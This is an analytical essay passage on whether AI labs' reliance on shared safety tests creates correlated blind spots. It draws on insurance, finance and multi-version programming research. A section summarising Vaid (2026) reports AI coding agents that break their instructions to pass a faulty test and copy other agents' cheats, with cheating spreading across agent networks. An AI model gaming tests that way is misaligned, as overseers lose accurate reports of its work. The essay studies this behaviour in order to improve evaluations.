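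Barr acknowledges that fixed rules would fit each bank's risks less closely. They could also give banks new ways to game them, since banks would know exactly which assets required little capital. For example, the fixed rule for triple-A mortgage securities before 2008 gave banks a strong reason to buy them, and a secret stress test would have changed that only if supervisors had acted on its results.

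## Where the comparison holds, and when one shared test is worth its risk

Shared models have caused trouble for insurers, banks and investment funds, but not always in ways that could happen to AI labs. The table compares the three fields.

| Question | AI safety tests | Hurricane models | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is the source? | METR has worked with five developers and some labs share benchmarks, but labs also run private tests | In 2024, 50% of Bermuda's large insurers used only AIR and 37% only RMS | Three agencies rated most mortgage securities, and the Fed tests all large banks with one set of models |
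| Are its errors shown to be shared? | Yes for AI graders and two public benchmarks, but nobody has measured it for the labs' full sets of tests | Partly: vendors use the same storm records but reach very different estimates | Yes for mortgage ratings, but not for banks that might copy the Fed |
| What spreads the harm? | No link through prices; other links are possible | One storm hits many insurers, and a bankrupt reinsurer can't pay its customers | Forced sales, and lenders who refuse to renew loans |
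| How soon does reality reveal the error? | Quickly for obvious failures, perhaps only after an attack for hidden ones | Often after decades | Within days in August 2007, after several years for mortgages |
| What backstop exists? | Labs can restrict models they host, but can't recall downloaded ones | Capital, safety margins and reinsurance | Capital and emergency loans from central banks |

Heavy reliance on a few suppliers doesn't reliably indicate danger by itself. The quant funds that lost money together in August 2007 had similar portfolios but no common supplier. Bermuda's insurers depend heavily on models from two vendors, but the best-known disputes about those vendors were about sudden increases in estimates, not losses that the models had failed to predict.

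Shared mistakes do the most damage when something links the firms that make them. In finance the link is often a price, because one firm's forced sale can lower it and force another firm to sell. Insurers can fail together without such a chain, since a single storm can damage property that dozens of them cover.

AI labs are not linked through prices in this way. If one lab releases a model with a hidden danger, its competitors' models do not become more dangerous. Anyone who believes that shared tests create systemic risk in AI therefore has to identify something else that makes joint failures worse than separate ones.

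### What could link the labs

Several labs might release dangerous models together because the models had all passed the same test. Their models would have to become dangerous at about the same time, which is plausible. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic each succeeded on about 70% of its hardest hacking tasks.

The number of labs that fail before anyone notices depends on how quickly the danger becomes visible. Suppose six labs release such models two months apart. If the first model causes obvious harm within a month, the other five can hold theirs back. If the harm takes five months to appear, three models are already in use, and if it takes a year, all six are.

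Some dangers, such as a simple jailbreak that users share online, would probably come to light quickly. But if a model gave useful advice to someone building a biological weapon, there might be no public sign of it until the attack. Shared tests are riskier for dangers that stay hidden, because the other labs don't learn of the first failure in time.

Another possible link is that many products run on a few models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) noted that hundreds of applications already used OpenAI's GPT-3. A fault in such a model can affect all the products built on it, and this danger would remain even if each lab used its own tests.

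A shared test can make a missed danger worse, though, by leaving customers with no safe alternative. Suppose a hospital uses one lab's model and keeps a competitor's as a backup. Both models have the same danger, any test misses it 10% of the time, and the first model has passed by mistake. If the labs use independent tests, there is a 10% chance that the backup has passed too. If they use the same test and it gives the same verdict each time, the backup has certainly passed.

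### Agents that copy cheating

Bad behaviour can also pass from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Cheating meant breaking these instructions to pass the faulty test.

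When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always prevent more cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. Agents could learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

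Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no label saying whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

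These results have several limits:

- All the agents in the networks used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the networks don't show whether cheating would spread between different labs' models.
- Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.
- The behaviour did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.
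- Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours. The team experiments, where Vaid chose what each agent saw, are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing resistant models with others in a network might slow the spread, but Vaid did not test this. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

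The experiments do show something that safety testing may miss. An agent that cheats 7% of the time when working alone may look fairly safe, but the same agent could cheat almost every time in a team. If all labs test their agents one at a time, they could all miss this, even if they use different questions. Vaid recommends evaluations in which agents can see the graded work of other agents.

### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse decisions

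The dangers discussed so far arise when a shared test is wrong about something important. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can also do harm in normal conditions. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. Both firms may sensibly choose the algorithm, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

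Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two equally ordinary. Each firm's own ranking identifies the excellent applicant half the time and is otherwise random. The algorithm's ranking identifies the excellent applicant 70% of the time and is also otherwise random. The firms hire in a random order, and the second firm chooses from the two remaining applicants.

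If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the excellent applicant only when it guesses and puts that person last. The chance of this is 30% × 1/3, or 10%. If both use their own rankings, the firm that hires first misses the excellent applicant a third of the time (50% × 2/3). When it does, the other firm also misses that person a quarter of the time (50% × 1/2), so the chance that both miss is 8.3%. The less accurate rankings work better together because the second firm judges the excellent applicant independently.

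But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. Switching to it raises a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant from 45.8% to 54.2% if the competitor ranks applicants itself, and from 40.8% to 45% if the competitor already uses the algorithm.

The loss from sharing is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. Sharing is better if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the example above means identifying the excellent applicant more than 75% of the time. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one common model of these errors, sharing affects the result only by changing how accurate the rankings are.

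Testing AI models for danger differs from hiring because labs don't choose from a common pool. If one lab finds a danger in its own model, that doesn't change which models another lab must test. A more accurate shared test therefore reduces the average number of misses, although it also makes the remaining misses happen together. So the hiring result doesn't show that each lab should have its own test.

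The comparison is more relevant when several evaluators examine the same model. If two evaluators use the same test, and it misses a danger 10% of the time, they will both miss that danger 10% of the time. If they use independent tests that each miss it 20% of the time, they will both miss it only 4% of the time, so in this case a second independent test helps more than a more accurate shared one.

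### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. They examine the common worry that if all employers use one algorithm, some people will never find work, and point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. The choice of algorithm affects only who those ten are.

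Danger testing has no such limit. One lab's release doesn't use up a place that another lab needs, so a bad test can pass every dangerous model. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on this limit in hiring. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. AI safety tests are probably closer to medical screening, where a faulty test can miss the same disease in every patient.

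Hedden and Raghavan's most useful idea for AI labs is to combine several algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, they compared firms that all used one estimate of each applicant's quality, firms that each made their own estimate, and firms that all used the average of those separate estimates. The shared average worked best, with separate estimates close behind and the single estimate last. If the estimates have independent errors, averaging 25 of them reduces the typical error to a fifth of a single estimate's.

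Labs could similarly share the results of several tests and all combine them in the same way. The gain would be smaller if the tests made similar mistakes, as AI graders from different companies often do. Combining results also costs money and requires companies to share information. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt it will always be practical.

Hedden and Raghavan find a stronger argument for variety in the search for new information. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has worked better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, a group that shares all its information may abandon it for good. Several separate groups are less likely to all make this mistake. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, people were more likely to discover which option was better when there were more separate groups.

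AI safety researchers face a similar problem because nobody has a complete list of dangers. If early tests find no sign of a danger, a single evaluator may stop looking for it, while one of several independent groups might continue. This is a good reason to fund more than one research programme, even if labs use the same main test for release decisions. A shared evaluator could also set aside part of its budget for unusual tests. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little experimentation can prevent this kind of failure.

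### Shared parts and missing data

Labs might hope to judge their exposure by listing the data and models their tests share. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether this would work by measuring how often several AI systems all failed the same person, and dividing that by the rate expected if the failures were independent.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained groups of systems to predict things such as a person's employment and health insurance from US Census data. In some groups, all the systems learned from the same people's records, and in others, each system learned from a separate sample. The systems with shared data generally failed the same people more often, but the two kinds of group were about equally accurate, so a lab that compared only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

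Sharing a model had less predictable effects. The researchers built systems to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. Systems built on CLIP, a widely used image model, had fewer joint failures than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In experiments with text, the number of joint failures depended partly on how the researchers adapted the underlying model.

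These systems were small by 2026 standards, but the results are a good reason to measure shared errors directly, because two AI graders built on the same model may be less alike than they seem.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers can use a single dataset to train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on where the errors come from. Some arise from random choices during training, so models retrained with different random choices may fail on different cases. Under certain conditions, the chance that they all fail on the same case falls exponentially with the number of models.

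Other errors arise because the data contain no examples of a rare case. Suppose one in every 1,000 harmful requests asks for a rare kind of dangerous help. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. That chance falls to 5% with 3,000 requests and 1% with 4,600. Five AI graders that learned only from a sample without examples might all miss the danger, and a vote among them would not reveal the problem.

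Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more independent data can solve this problem. Their proof concerns simple systems that sort cases into two groups. A large language model might still recognise the rare danger from its earlier training, but a lab can't count on that. To reduce shared blind spots, the lab may need to collect new examples instead of training more graders on the ones it already has.

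### What separate teams achieve

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports what is still one of the clearest tests of whether people working separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two US universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

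Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

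About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. From one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. All the common faults that the researchers first examined affected programs from both universities, so bad habits learned from the same teachers cannot alone explain them. The student with the most experience of similar software also made several of the common mistakes.

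Knight and Leveson were cautious because they had studied only one fairly small program, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. They concluded that using several programs could be much less reliable than the assumption of independence suggested, but not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and its results show how useful imperfect diversity can be. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial test. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

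The researchers then grouped the programs in threes and used the majority's answer. This reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. The majority would have been wrong less than once in a million cases if the programs had failed independently, but their diversity still removed two-thirds of the failures.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the common failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Two evaluators who start from the same description of a danger could likewise leave out the same thing, so at least one of them should decide for itself what the danger might look like.

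Researchers can't fully confirm that two tests are independent when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 dangers would get past both of two AI tests, a lab would need to plant about 30,000 dangers in models and have none get past both. If it planted 300 and none got past both, it could claim only that the joint miss rate was below about 1%. Planting 300 would still be enough to reveal a large overlap in what the two tests miss.

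### When to share a test

A shared test is most clearly worth its risk when labs use it alongside their own tests, as they can with a shared outside evaluator. In the earlier example, six labs with separate tests had a 47% chance that at least one would miss the danger. If they added an independent common test that misses the danger 5% of the time, that chance would fall to about 2.3%.

If the six labs drop their own tests and use only the common one, the chance that any of them fails is 5%, but if one fails, they all do. Relying on the common test alone is easier to justify when one bad release is enough to cause the harm than when a joint failure would leave customers with no safe model to use.

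Labs can reduce the remaining risk in several ways, but none of them is free.

An evaluator could write 1,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. The two halves should be equally difficult, so a model that did much better on the public half would probably have learned from those questions. But outsiders could not check the secret questions for mistakes, and the evaluator would have to replace any that leaked. A lab might also record the questions when an evaluator runs them on its systems. The secret half would not reveal a danger the question writers had never considered, since the same people wrote both halves.

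A second evaluator with a different method can make a pair of tests safer even if its own test is less reliable. If two tests each miss a danger 10% of the time, and half of those misses have a common cause, both miss it about 5% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent test that misses the danger 30% of the time reduces the joint rate to 3%.

Ghanem points out that switching to a different kind of method can help more than switching to a different AI company. A program that runs an attack and checks whether it worked doesn't depend on a language model's judgement in the same way. People can also provide an independent check, but only if they form their own view before reading the AI's verdict.

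The second evaluator needs staff, access to the model and time before release. The two evaluators will sometimes disagree, and if either can stop a release, safe models will face more delays. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that several independent versions of a program used to cost several times as much as one, but that AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. AI could also make new safety tests cheaper to write, but tests written by similar models may have the same blind spots, so the most useful kind of diversity will probably remain expensive.

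Labs could add a safety margin by assuming that a model is somewhat more dangerous than its score suggests, much as insurers add loading factors to their estimated losses. Suppose a lab requires stronger safeguards when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If more thorough testing usually raises scores by ten percentage points, the lab could require those safeguards at 40%.

Some models that score between 40% and 50% would then face unnecessary restrictions, and a lab could lose customers to less cautious competitors. A margin also won't reveal a danger that the test has no questions about.

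The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recommends that insurers practise for the failure of a model, as pilots practise manual landings and equipment failures. AI labs could run a similar drill by assuming that a shared biology test had been passing dangerous models for six months. Each lab would list the releases that relied on the test and its other safety evidence for each. It would then work out how quickly it could retest those models and restrict them if necessary.

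A drill would take staff time and might require labs to reveal which tests they depend on most, which they may not want competitors to know. The working party suggests that insurers monitoring these risks could exchange information through a trusted third party or regulator, and AI labs could do the same. A drill could shorten the time between discovering a fault and responding to it, though it would not make a miss less likely.

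It would also show where a quick response is impossible. A lab can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Labs that can't afford a second evaluator for every model should therefore prioritize the models they plan to release for download.
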